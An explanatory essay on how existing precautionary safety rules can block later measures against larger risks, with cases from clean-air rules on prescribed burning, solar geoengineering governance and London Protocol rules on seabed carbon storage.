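# When existing safety rules block later measures against larger risks

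## What it means for a safety rule to block a safety measure

Suppose a factory once poisoned a town's reservoir, and the council responded by banning anyone from adding chemicals to the water. The rule works well for twenty years. Then a parasite gets into the reservoir, and the town's engineers want to kill it with chlorine, which the rule forbids. Until the council changes the rule, the engineers must either break the law or leave the parasite in the drinking water.

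Similar conflicts have arisen in environmental law, biosafety, computer security and, more recently, the regulation of artificial intelligence. The council's rule is a precautionary rule, which restricts an activity before anyone has proved harm from it, because the harm could be serious. The chlorination is a blocked measure, an action that would reduce a risk but that an existing rule forbids, delays or discourages. The council faces a risk trade-off, a choice in which reducing one risk raises another or leaves it in place. If changing the rule takes a two-thirds vote or the consent of every neighbouring town, the rule also has entrenchment, which is whatever makes an adopted rule hard to change.

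Entrenchment usually has a purpose. Without it, a polluter with friends on the council could get a rule repealed, and people who invest because of a rule lose money when it changes. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2020) lists that instability among the drawbacks of reviewing rules on a schedule. He also warns that if rules are left alone as science, technology and public values change, a rule that did more good than harm when it was adopted can become outdated and give worse results.

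### The precautionary principle

Many such rules draw on the precautionary principle, which people often sum up as "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that the principle's supporters had cases like asbestos in mind. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time it came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

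The precautionary principle has many wordings. At the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a more demanding version at Wingspread, Wisconsin, under which whoever proposes an activity that raises a threat of harm should bear the burden of proof.

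The two wordings lead to different decisions about the reservoir. Under the Rio wording, stretched a little to cover drinking water, doubt about whether chlorine will kill the parasite is not a reason to delay trying it. Under the Wingspread wording, the engineers would first have to prove that adding chlorine is safe, because they are the ones proposing an activity. But the Wingspread group also wanted decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing, so a council that followed this advice would also have to consider the risk of leaving the parasite untreated.

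### Five ways a rule can block a measure

The most direct way for a safety rule to block a safety measure is to ban it outright, as at the reservoir, where the measure is one of the acts the rule forbids. A ban can also remove something that nobody had thought of as a protection. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the example of nuclear power. A country that bans it will probably burn more fossil fuel, and so takes on what he calls a substitute risk.

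Other rules leave the decision to an official but limit what the official may consider. If a water officer may approve a chemical only when it does no harm to fish, the officer will count the fish it would kill but not the children it would keep from getting sick. This is one-sided accounting, which counts the harm a measure causes but not the harm it prevents, and it can happen without bad faith. Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, traces much of it to how responsibilities are divided among agencies. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates acid deposition, which comes mostly from coal plants, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates reactors, so neither agency can weigh one risk against the other. Wiener also attributes one-sided accounting to mental shortcuts, the effort of making wider decisions, and the absence of the people affected by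 the side effects.

An approval process can block a safety measure by taking so long that approval comes too late. Long testing of medicines before sale, a familiar example, protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from patients who need them during those months, a problem called "drug lag". Sunstein thinks people overlook the second group because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size. A drug that kills someone causes a scandal, but people whom an unapproved drug would have saved usually don't know that it could have helped them.

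A rule can also block a measure that it may not forbid. Suppose the council had banned "pollutants". A lawyer might say that chlorine probably isn't one, but an engineer who faces prosecution if the lawyer is wrong, and gets no reward otherwise, may well decide not to use it. Legal uncertainty of this sort leaves few traces, since nobody applies for permission, no official refuses and no court rules, so its effects are hard to prove and easy to exaggerate.

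Finally, a rule can misclassify a protective act as a harmful one because the two look alike. An alarm triggered by any chemical added to a water supply will go off whether an engineer is treating the water or someone is poisoning it. Similarly, a rule against smoke can treat prescribed burning, in which foresters light small fires to use up the fuel for large ones, as ordinary pollution. Better drafting does not always solve the problem, because sometimes the two acts differ only in purpose, and a poisoner can claim to be treating the water.

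One rule may block a safety measure in several of these ways at once, and fixing one problem may not fix another. For example, an exemption, which is a lasting exception written into the rule, can remove the obstacle created by a ban, but it is less helpful to an engineer who cannot tell whether it covers her.

### Four tests for a genuine case

Anyone who finds a rule inconvenient has a motive to say that it causes deaths. Those who benefit from a rule also have a motive to defend it on safety grounds. Sunstein observes that European farmers invoke precaution to stifle American competitors, who rely more on genetically modified crops. Even sincere claims need checking. Wiener's 1998 article *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" means caused by the treatment) opens with a long list of protective policies that may have harmful side effects, from dams to police chases.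 In a footnote, he says he does not vouch for the examples and that some of the claims are "no doubt exaggerated".

A genuine case of a rule blocking a safety measure should pass four tests.

1. The rule came first. If legislators knew about the measure and wrote the rule to stop it, they made the trade-off on purpose. They may have made it badly, but that is a different complaint.
2. The rule stopped the measure, and cost or politics did not. The best evidence is usually a comparison: whether the same measure went ahead in places without the rule, or in the same place after the rule changed.
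3. The measure would have worked.
4. The risk it addressed was larger than the one the rule controls.

The third test is the hardest to apply because a measure that was never taken has no results. Evidence has to come from trials, other countries or a later period, and each of these may differ from the original situation in important ways.

The fourth calls for comparing like with like. Wiener uses the example of workers who clean up asbestos. People who oppose a clean-up may cite the full danger of that job, when the relevant figure is how much more dangerous it is than the work those workers would otherwise do. Similarly, the relevant part of the larger risk is the part the measure would remove, which may be small even where the whole risk is enormous.

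### A simple calculation

Wiener holds that regulators should neither ignore side effects nor refuse to tolerate any. They should aim for the widest gap between the risk a policy removes and the risk it adds, while keeping an eye on what the analysis itself costs. The same aim yields a rule of thumb for blocked measures. Say the measure cuts the larger risk by L if it works, and that it works with probability p. It adds harm h of the kind the rule controls. It also costs e, because other people exploit the exception. Allowing it is worthwhile when

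pL > h + e

With L = 100, h = 10 and e = 15, p must exceed 25/100, or 0.25.

At the reservoir, h is the harm the chlorine does, and e is the harm from factories that pass their waste off as water treatment. Since e depends more on the exception than on the chlorine, rewording the exception can change it. If only the town's own engineers may use the exception and e falls to 5, the measure needs a probability of just over 0.15, but if anybody may use it and e rises to 50, the measure needs more than 0.6. An advocate who discusses only L and h leaves out e, which the rule's defenders often care about most.

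Disagreement about p affects the decision only if the experts' estimates fall on both sides of 0.25. If the estimates run from 0.4 to 0.8, the engineers can proceed before the experts agree, since every estimate is above 0.25. If they run from 0.1 to 0.6, the calculation doesn't show whether to proceed, because the measure does a net 15 units of harm at 0.1 and a net 35 units of good at 0.6. A small trial that narrows the range could then be very useful, provided that the rule permits trials.

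When nobody can give a probability, two of the rules that decision theorists have proposed can lead to opposite choices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for unclear reasons. Iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. In every case it harms the land animals that drink there. Suppose the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals scores −5. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, favours leaving the lake alone, because the worst case is then −12 instead of −17. Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret in hindsight, favours the iron acetate, because using it could turn out at most 5 points worse than leaving the lake alone, while leaving the lake alone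 could turn out 7 points worse than using it.

A blocked measure has the same structure. If the whole of the larger risk is 100, and the other figures stay as they were, the losses are:

| | Measure works | Measure fails |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it | 25 | 125 |
| Forbid it | 100 | 100 |

Maximin favours forbidding the measure, because the worst case is 100 if it is forbidden and 125 if it is allowed. Minimax regret favours allowing it, because the largest possible regret is 25 from allowing the measure and 75 from forbidding it when it would have worked. With only two outcomes, minimax regret gives the same answer as setting p at one half.

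Maximin looks like a poor guide here because it would forbid any measure that might fail, however small h and e were. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the rule for some environmental decisions, but only when several conditions hold. One is that the cautious choice guarantees an acceptable outcome, and forbidding the chlorine guarantees only that the parasite stays. Maximin becomes somewhat more plausible if the exception could itself lead to a catastrophe, for example by letting someone release something worse than the parasite.

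### The dispute over comparing risks

People disagree about whether regulators should do calculations like this. Wiener, John Graham and Sunstein have made much of the case in favour. Wiener and Graham's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk* supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

Sunstein argues against a strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even when the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some such risk, so the strong version forbids everything. People who find guidance in it must be looking at only some of the risks. He cites the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, who worried in 2001 that a strict limit on arsenic in drinking water would drive some small water companies out of business. Their customers would then dig wells, which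 could contain more arsenic than the tap water had.

Comparing the lives a safety measure saves with the lives it takes can show where to look for a better measure, as it did with car airbags. By the US government's 1997 count, which Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both kinds saved more lives than they took, but the ratio was about 79 to 1 on the driver's side and only about 5 to 1 on the passenger's side. The lower ratio was a reason to look for what Wiener calls a "risk-superior" move, one that reduces both risks together. Regulators and manufacturers found two: putting children in the back seat and building airbags that adjust to the occupant.

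Defenders of the precautionary principle can fairly reply to Sunstein that most versions of it apply only to severe dangers, and that the historical record suggests the harms from regulating and from not regulating are seldom equal, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Sunstein does not object to weaker versions, which say only that regulators need not wait for certainty. He also grants that the principle can be useful in practice by drawing attention to risks that governments neglect.

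Another objection, made by Rascoff and Revesz in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, is that analysts tend to look for the harmful side effects of rules and overlook the helpful ones. For example, limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust cleaned the air, as intended, but also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Wiener responds that *Risk vs. Risk* had already called for counting both kinds of effect, while Rascoff and Revesz read Graham and Wiener as having defended leaving out the helpful ones. Whichever reading of the book is right, h in the calculation above should include any side benefit of the rule that would be lost by making an exception.

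Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. As Sunstein says, people care about more than the expected number of deaths. They also care whether those exposed to a risk chose it, whether the risk falls unfairly on one group, whether it could become a catastrophe, and whether future generations will bear it. A measure can reduce total expected harm and still be wrong for one of these reasons.

### Solar geoengineering

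The argument has been especially sharp over solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the Earth by reflecting a small share of incoming sunlight. Its supporters want governments to weigh its dangers against those of climate change. McLaren (2023), in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, accepts that some comparison is necessary and that precaution can hold back useful technologies over fears that never come true. But he thinks the comparisons so far have favoured geoengineering. McLaren, a researcher at UCLA's law school, formerly ran Friends of the Earth Scotland.

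He objects partly to the scenarios that analysts compare. Modellers nearly always assume that geoengineering is well governed, in effect by a single decision-maker for the whole world, and analysts then compare this with a future in which efforts to cut emissions have failed. He wants the same degree of optimism or pessimism on both sides. If the analysis includes extreme outcomes such as climate tipping points, he thinks it should also include the rapid warming that would follow if geoengineering stopped abruptly. He also asks analysts to include political dangers that are hard to measure, to repeat the analysis before each major step, including a large expansion of research, and to involve the people most exposed to harm.

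The other part of the complaint is that "geoengineering or climate disaster" is a false choice, because it leaves out every other policy that could reduce the same risk. If a measure the rule already permits would remove 70 of the 100 units of risk, the blocked measure can remove at most the remaining 30. With h + e still at 25, it then needs a probability above 0.83 rather than 0.25. McLaren does not argue for a security mindset instead, because he expects analysts who think only in worst cases to overstate the dangers of geoengineering and shut down open research.

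Opponents and supporters of solar geoengineering both appeal to precaution, which Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, call the symmetry problem. They point out that opponents call the technology too dangerous to pursue, while supporters have always presented it as a precaution in case emissions cuts fall short. Their work received money from a European research project on the conditions for responsible research into solar geoengineering, and it concerns a current decision about which research the EU and its member states should fund or permit.

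Opponents of geoengineering research mostly fear its political effects. It might build momentum towards deployment, weaken the will to cut emissions, or provoke conflict between states. Davies and Vinders consider these fears plausible enough for the law to take into account, but compare blocking research because of them to rejecting a lung cancer treatment because it might encourage smoking. EU law also requires proportionality, so officials would have to consider whether a milder measure than refusal would be enough, such as keeping emissions targets legally separate from any geoengineering programme. Using precaution to block research is also awkward because research is normally the precautionary response, and a ban on experiments would help to keep p in dispute.

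Their solution is procedural. The precautionary principle in EU law still applies when there are dangers on both sides, but it governs how officials decide and leaves them wide discretion over what to decide. They must survey the scientific evidence on every course of action, including inaction. Davies and Vinders argue that the European Commission's own advisers failed to do this in 2024. The expert report on solar geoengineering examined the dangers of developing it but neglected the danger of not having it if emissions stay high. A separate ethics opinion used similar reasoning to recommend a temporary moratorium on large-scale experiments. Here the one-sided weighing of risks was in advice, before any rule existed. The advice may still have been right, and Davies and Vinders themselves say that most people would want theory and small experiments to come before large ones.

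On this reading, EU law also limits how permanent a decision can be. Precautionary decisions are provisional, and the EU's highest court has ruled that authorities must revisit them as the science and circumstances change. A permanent ban on geoengineering would therefore be unlawful, as would an irrevocable commitment to develop it.

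## US clean air law and prescribed burning

Foresters and landowners in the United States burn about 9.4 million acres a year on purpose, partly to reduce the fuel for wildfires (Sabo 2025, *Written Testimony of the National Association of State Foresters*). Sabo, who runs Georgia's forestry agency, told the Senate that nearly everyone agrees the country needs many more of these prescribed burns. But their smoke contains fine particles, and the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, limits those particles.

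Under the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits for six pollutants. The most important limit for smoke covers PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across. They get deep into the lungs and into the blood, and their effects range from sore eyes to heart failure and death. Wildfires produced about 30% of the fine particles emitted directly in the country in 2017, according to *Wildfire Smoke*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

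States measure the air at fixed monitors and write plans for staying within the limits. If an area's readings are too high, the EPA declares it a "nonattainment" area, and the state must restrict emissions there, often at considerable cost. In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual PM2.5 limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, so many more areas now risk nonattainment status.

States can ask the EPA to exclude air quality readings caused by exceptional events. Congress provided for this in 2005, and the EPA's current regulation, the Exceptional Events Rule, dates from 2016. The Clean Air Act defines an exceptional event as one that affects air quality, that nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented, and that is either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur in the same place. The EPA must also agree that the event qualifies, so the state files a "demonstration", which is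 evidence that a particular event caused a particular high reading.

### Why wildfire smoke is easier to leave out

A wildfire fits the definition fairly well. The state has to show that the smoke caused the high reading, but the EPA has generally not asked whether anyone could have prevented the fire, as Nathan Richardson, Matthew Wibbenmeyer and Alan Krupnick explain in *The Wildfire Emissions Protection Act May Have Unintended Consequences*, published in November 2026 by the environmental economics think tank Resources for the Future.

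A planned burn fits the exemption badly because somebody lights it deliberately, could have decided against it, and will probably burn the same land again when the fuel grows back. The 2016 rule makes planned burns eligible anyway, through what the three researchers call "legal contortions". The state must certify that it runs a smoke management programme, or show that the burn's manager took basic precautions such as working out where the wind would carry the smoke. Sabo wants Congress to settle the matter in the Act, because the Supreme Court has ruled that courts cannot defer to an agency's reading of the law.

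The paperwork is a further obstacle. An environmental lawyer who works with advocates of planned burning wrote, in a comment on the forestry blog post *Can Someone Explain?*, that experienced EPA staff needed three months to prepare one example demonstration for a planned burn. The lawyer wrote that state regulators refuse the permit or attach conditions that make a high pollution reading unlikely, to avoid having to attempt such a filing.

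The result is one-sided accounting. Suppose a stretch of forest would give off 100 units of smoke in a wildfire, and there is an even chance of a wildfire before the fuel grows back. A planned burn gives off 17 units and halves the smoke from any wildfire that follows. If the EPA leaves out wildfire smoke but counts smoke from planned burns, the figures are:

| | Expected smoke in the air | Expected smoke in the official count |
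|---|---|---|
| No planned burn | 50 | 0 |
| Planned burn | 42 | 17 |

A prescribed burn reduces smoke overall but worsens the state's air quality record. An official whose job is to keep the area within the limit therefore has a reason to refuse it, even if she knows about the benefit.

### How often states have asked, and how often they have won

By September 2022, the EPA had accepted 26 demonstrations, some only in part, for wildfires that burned between 2013 and 2020. LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, reviewed thousands of pages of regulatory records and found that local regulators noted almost 700 exceptional events of all kinds from 2016 until about the summer of 2023. The EPA adjusted the data for 139 of them.

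When Sabo testified in September 2025, the EPA had only ever processed one demonstration for a planned burn, in Nevada County, California. This was the example that EPA staff had helped to prepare. In April 2026, the House sponsors of a reform were still citing a single success.

Until the Nevada County case, nobody had used the procedure for a planned burn, so that number does not mean that the EPA turned down many requests. Some states did not need the procedure under the looser limit, and others may have found it easier to restrict burning. After the 2024 change, the National Association of State Foresters (2024) told the EPA that at least 27 states besides Georgia would probably need a workable procedure.

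Georgia is the first real test of the procedure. The state filed 129 demonstrations for high readings between 2021 and 2023, 89 of them for planned burns, and by September 2025 the EPA had neither approved nor refused any. One filing by Georgia EPD, the state's environmental regulator, covers 40 days at a single monitor in Augusta. Excluding the days covered by these filings would bring monitors in six places, including Atlanta and Augusta, within the new limit.

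### Whether planned burns reduce smoke

Strong evidence shows that planned burns make later wildfires less severe. In 2021 the EPA, working with the Forest Service and two other federal bodies, published an assessment that compared planned fire with wildfire, using the western United States as a case study. Szabo (2025) quotes its finding that decades of evidence show planned burns can reduce both the fuel on the ground and the severity of fires (*EPA Policy on Provisions to Allow Wildland Prescribed Fire*). According to the assessment, officials can also warn people before a planned burn so that they can protect themselves from the smoke.

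Planned burns make smoke too, so a less severe wildfire later does not necessarily mean less smoke in total. Reason's *The Clean Air Act Is Making Our Air Dirtier*, a 2025 opinion article, cites a recent Californian study which found that land foresters had treated burned less severely and gave off less PM2.5 overall, even counting smoke from the treatment. The article gives no figures for either effect. The comparison also seems to cover only land that a wildfire later reached, since only that land could burn less severely. On land that no wildfire reached, the planned burn produced smoke without directly preventing any.

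Whether a planned burn reduces total smoke therefore depends largely on how often a wildfire reaches treated land before the fuel grows back. The table's figure of 17 units comes from Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, who said in the House debate transcribed in the Congressional Record's *Fire Improvement and Reforming Exceptional Events Act* (2026) that a planned burn can emit as little as 17% of what a wildfire does. He named no study, and "as little as" suggests a favourable case. If a burn emits 17% and halves the smoke of a later wildfire, it reduces total expected smoke only when the chance of that wildfire is above 34%. At a 20% chance, the expected smoke is 20 units without the burn and 27 with it.

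In Georgia, an average forest acre is far less likely to burn in a wildfire. Wildfires burned about 21,760 acres in the 2025 fiscal year, which is at most about one in 1,100 of the state's 24.2 million forest acres. Georgians burn about 1.5 million acres a year on purpose. If a planned burn produces 17% as much smoke per acre as a wildfire, these burns produce as much smoke as 255,000 acres of wildfire. To prevent as much smoke as they produce, they would have to prevent wildfires on about 255,000 acres every year, nearly twelve times the area that wildfires burned in fiscal 2025.

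Planned burns may be preventing larger wildfires in Georgia. Wildfires there are small partly because landowners burn so much and partly because fire crews arrive within 26 minutes on average, and nobody can tell from today's figures how the forests would burn after decades without planned burns. Treated land can also stop a fire before it spreads to untreated land, which an acre-by-acre calculation misses. Treated land seems more likely to meet a wildfire in the West, where fires burned more than 500,000 acres in Utah alone in the 2026 season and managers can choose to treat the land most likely to burn.

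The harm from a ton of smoke also depends on where it goes. A burn manager can wait for a wind that blows away from town, while wildfire smoke may settle on a city for weeks. People burn land to protect homes, wildlife habitat and timber as well as air. The case for more burning in the fire-prone West is therefore good, but the evidence does not show that each planned burn reduces the smoke people breathe.

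### Whether the air rule is the real obstacle

Indigenous peoples practised planned burning for centuries before the Clean Air Act. But the exclusion rules came before the present push to expand it. In January 2022 the Forest Service adopted a strategy to reduce fuel on 20 million acres of national forest over ten years, and on up to 30 million acres of other land in the West.

Regional differences suggest that the Clean Air Act doesn't account for most of the shortfall in prescribed burning. It applies in every state, yet 63% of the acreage Americans burned on purpose in 2020 was in the South. Researchers at Resources for the Future attribute this to culture, topography and land ownership.

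Prescribed burning faces other limits besides air rules. Dickie (2026), in *Are Multibillion-Dollar Wildfire Payouts Undermining Efforts to Make Forests Less Flammable?*, reports that burners see possible costly lawsuits and rising insurance rates as complications. Managers can burn only when the fuel and weather are right, and the danger that a fire will escape limits burning near towns, where it might protect the most people. The effect of staffing is harder to assess. Georgia has 3,821 certified burners, and its forestry agency now also lights fires from drones, which cover an average of 595 acres per flight hour. A state without such a workforce could not burn on Georgia's scale even if the EPA ignored all the smoke.

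Still, the air rule has begun to matter, even in the South. Georgia does a lot of planned burning, but Georgia EPD wrote in its replies to public comments on its filings that it and the state's forestry agency were looking at new ways to restrict the practice to reduce the number of high readings.

Another example from Georgia suggests that restrictions need not reduce burning. People burn about 400,000 acres a year around the city of Albany, mostly in February and March. Landowners and officials set up a pilot project there when they learned that the EPA was revising the particle limit. In 2025 the project focused on burns upwind of the city. That season the area burned was about average, and the monitors recorded one daily reading above the limit, which the partners traced to smoke from Columbus. This is weak evidence because it covers one season in one place, and the weather may have helped.

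The air rule is probably a secondary obstacle to prescribed burning in most of the West, and a growing one where pollution readings are close to the new limit. Exactly how much burning it prevents is unknown, because the official figures include requests to the EPA but not permits that states refused or burns that nobody proposed.

### The health case for counting planned smoke

Smoke from both prescribed burns and wildfires contains particles that worsen heart and lung disease and contribute to early deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Wildland Fire Smoke, Air Quality, and Health* (2026). Children, older adults, pregnant women and people with chronic illnesses are most at risk.

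Leaving smoke readings out of the average doesn't make the air cleaner. Suppose a monitor averages 10 micrograms per cubic meter over a year, and leaving out the days with smoke from planned burns lowers the average to 8.5. The area now meets the limit of 9, and the state no longer has to reduce emissions from factories or traffic, but the people who live there still breathe air that averages 10. If the smoke days count, the state has to reduce pollution somewhere. It could restrict burning, or it could clean up another source and let the burning continue.

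This argument is stronger where smoke is frequent. Forty smoky days at one monitor in three years look more like a normal local condition than an exceptional event, though an occasional smoky day may deserve that label. Some of those fires have purposes other than preventing wildfire. In one filing, Georgia EPD attributes two of them to growing timber. The Albany partners also began managing their smoke more carefully because they expected it to count.

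Sabo answers that most American forests will burn eventually, so people can choose only between planned and unplanned smoke. This is persuasive for a dry western forest with a century of accumulated fuel, but less so as a reason to leave out every planned burn in every state.

The EPA could also end the unequal treatment without leaving more smoke out of the count. In a 2025 paper, the Resources for the Future researchers proposed that the EPA excuse wildfire smoke only if the state has policies for preventing severe fires, including planned burns. A state that refused to burn would then risk having its wildfire smoke counted.

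### The repairs so far

The EPA first tried to make the existing procedure easier. In 2024 it published the Nevada County demonstration as an example, followed by a template for others, as EPA's *Treatment of Air Quality Monitoring Data Influenced by Exceptional Events* records. In March 2025 it announced that it would reconsider the rule. It was still working on that revision in June 2026, when it released improved maps and smoke-tracking tools for states (EPA 2026). The EPA could do all of this, and decide Georgia's cases, without a change in the law.

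In a memo of 16 October 2025, Aaron Szabo, the head of the EPA's air office, told the agency's regional offices that they should work to keep provisions restricting planned burning out of state plans for meeting the air quality limits. The memo is non-binding guidance.

Szabo wrote only that planned burns are eligible for exclusion if they meet the existing criteria. A state that follows his advice therefore gives up one way of reducing the smoke and still has to file a demonstration for every high reading it wants to leave out. Several people have read more into the guidance than this. Heller (2025) reported in *EPA promotes prescribed fires in clean air guidance* that smoke from planned burns should not count against states. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for the Act, argued on similar grounds that new legislation on burns was largely redundant.

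The House passed its own solution, the FIRE Act, in April 2026 by 220 votes to 198, as Heller (2026), in *Bill to ease clean air rules for prescribed fire clears House*, reported. The Senate's version is the Wildfire Emissions Prevention Act, introduced in July. The texts of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Fire Improvement and Reforming Exceptional Events Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Wildfire Emissions Prevention Act of 2026* (2026) differ in ways that matter:

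| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Planned burns | Creates a new category for burns and "similar" measures that reduce wildfire risk and follow state-approved practices | Makes planned burns eligible by name, for any planned land-management purpose, and includes tribes' cultural burning |
| Proof that smoke caused a high reading | A reasonable expectation is enough, for all events | A reasonable expectation is enough, for planned burns only |
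| Delay by the EPA | Sets no deadline, but the EPA must publish the status of every request each month | A request succeeds automatically after one year, though the EPA can later reverse this |
| Heat and drought | Removes the present bar on treating them as exceptional events | Keeps the bar |
| Industry | Lets states leave out smoke when a company must show that a new plant will not breach the limits | Prevents emissions from industrial plants from newly qualifying |

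Under either bill, a planned burn would no longer have to qualify as an event that nobody could prevent and that is unlikely to recur. The Senate bill would also limit delays to one year. Had that limit been in force, the demonstrations that Georgia filed in February 2025 would have been approved automatically in February 2026. The EPA would have to propose new regulations within 270 days and complete them within another 180. The bill authorises grants to protect schools and other community buildings from wildfire smoke, but provides no new money for them.

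Most House Democrats voted against the FIRE Act. Pallone said planned fire was "an essential tool" but called the bill a dishonest attempt to weaken the Clean Air Act, arguing that it would let states use a hot day or a dry spell to excuse industrial pollution. Palmer replied that he had "no idea where industry comes into this". However, his committee, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, announced the vote under the title *House Passes FIRE Act to Support States and Manufacturers*.

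Leaving out any smoke takes some pressure off every other source, so a benefit to manufacturers doesn't make the argument about wildfires false. The heat and drought provision is harder to defend, because foresters don't need it to carry out prescribed burns. The Senate's narrower bill omits it. That bill cleared committee by 19 votes to 0, and the full Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 29 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Wildfire bill to ease path for controlled burns passes Senate* (2026).

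The Senate bill's own weakness is that it treats all regions alike. The Resources for the Future researchers expect it to encourage useful burning in the West, but fear it could worsen air quality in the Southeast and the Great Plains. The bill also doesn't hold states accountable for wildfire smoke that results from neglecting their forests. The two chambers still have to agree on a text. As of mid-November 2026, the House could still vote on the Senate bill before the new Congress begins in January, when any bill that has not passed both chambers will lapse.

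## The London Protocol, carbon storage under the seabed and ocean fertilization

If the House passes the Senate's bill on planned burning and the president signs it, the law will change for every state at once. A treaty is harder to change, because its members can agree on an amendment and then wait years while each government decides whether to accept it. Two amendments to the London Protocol of 1996, a treaty against dumping waste at sea, still need acceptance from more governments. The 2009 amendment would let countries send carbon dioxide abroad for burial under the seabed. The 2013 amendment would restrict ocean fertilization, the practice of adding iron or other nutrients to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide.

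### How carbon storage came to count as dumping

The Protocol's parties intend it to replace the London Convention of 1972, which worked by listing dangerous materials. Countries could not dump anything on a blacklist, had to meet special conditions for anything on a grey list, and could dump everything else with a general permit. The Protocol has a "reverse list" instead, as the Zero Emissions Platform's *From barrier to enabler* explains. Countries may dump the materials that an annex names, and nothing else. (The Platform advises the EU on carbon storage and wants more of it.)

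A reverse list is a precautionary rule that also covers materials its drafters never considered. The protocol's drafters had not planned for carbon capture and storage, in which a company collects carbon dioxide from a factory or power station and pumps it into porous rock deep underground so that it doesn't warm the climate. The annex did not mention carbon dioxide, so pumping it under the seabed counted as dumping. This misclassification was understandable, since storage is in a sense waste disposal.

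The parties corrected this in 2006, the year the Protocol came into force, by adding carbon dioxide to the annex on three conditions that make the exemption hard to abuse. The carbon dioxide must go into rock beneath the seabed, not into the water, it must contain only incidental traces of other substances, and nobody may mix in chemicals or other waste to dispose of them.

That was enough for countries with suitable rock under their own waters. Others needed to send their carbon dioxide abroad, but Article 6 of the Protocol bans the export of waste for dumping. The ban makes sense for toxic waste, because a rich country could otherwise pay a poorer one with weak inspections to take it. But it also stopped Belgium from sending carbon dioxide to Norway, which has decades of experience in storing it. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to Article 6 that permits the export of carbon dioxide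 for storage.

### Why the 2009 amendment is still not in force

The Protocol makes an annex much easier to change than an article. A change to an annex takes effect after 100 days for every party that has not objected, but a change to an article needs formal acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. The 2006 amendment changed an annex, so it could take effect without formal acceptance, while the 2009 amendment to an article has had to wait for enough parties to accept it.

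Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counted 15 acceptances among 55 parties, but the amendment needed 37. Norway and Britain accepted first, in 2011, and France most recently, in 2025. Germany's parliament approved the amendment in March 2026, which should make Germany the sixteenth party to accept it. The Zero Emissions Platform now counts 56 parties and still puts the threshold at 37, but two-thirds of 56 is 37.3, so the amendment should need 38.

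New members have raised the number of acceptances the amendment needs. In 2009, when the Protocol had 37 parties, about 25 acceptances would have been enough. The amendment now needs at least 37. Nine governments accepted it between 2020 and 2025. At that rate, the remaining 22 acceptances would take almost 15 years, and the amendment would come into force around 2040.

Opposition probably explains little of the delay. The parties adopted the amendment themselves, and the treaty's secretariat keeps urging them to accept it. But a government with no plans to export carbon dioxide has little reason to spend parliamentary time on it. The threshold prevents hasty changes to the treaty, but it also delays changes that few governments oppose.

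### Applying the amendment early

In 2019 Norway, with support from Britain and the Netherlands, proposed that willing states apply the amendment provisionally, before it came into force. The parties agreed at their October meeting, according to *Addressing barriers to transboundary carbon capture and storage* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency that provides the treaty's secretariat.

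A country that wants to use this route must file a declaration with the IMO, make an agreement with the other country involved, and notify the IMO of the agreement. The two countries must settle who issues permits and who enforces them. Neither has to accept the 2009 amendment first, though most do.

By late 2025, 12 countries had filed declarations, and the IMO had received notice of 11 bilateral agreements, seven of them with Norway. Norway's Northern Lights project is operating, and Dixon and his colleagues at IEAGHG, a research body for carbon storage, told the 2025 meeting that provisional application had made it possible. Aramis, a Dutch project due to open in 2029 or 2030, is expected to take carbon dioxide from other countries. Japan is assessing four projects that would export carbon dioxide. The 2006 change is enough for a project that stores only its own country's carbon dioxide.

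The export ban was an obstacle, but it probably did not delay storage by ten years. The earliest agreement on the Platform's list dates from August 2022, almost three years after the resolution. Few projects can have been ready to export in 2019, let alone in 2009. A quicker amendment would not have made storage any less expensive or technically demanding.

Carbon storage also has critics. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes injection under the seabed as effectively irreversible and warns that a leak might be impossible to remedy. Others accept storage but want to restrict who can use it. According to IEAGHG's *London Convention & London Protocol 2024 Annual Meeting*, Germany argued in 2024 that the Protocol should permit storage only for industries that can't easily cut their emissions, and not for power stations. The marine conservation group ACOPS made a similar request a year later.

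The evidence that storage works is fairly good. *Geoengineering*, a chapter of the UN's World Ocean Assessment by Blackford, Alemu and colleagues, cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's (IPCC) view that storage in rock is the most certain way to keep carbon dioxide out of the air permanently. The parties have had most of their difficulty with procedure.

### The rules on ocean fertilization

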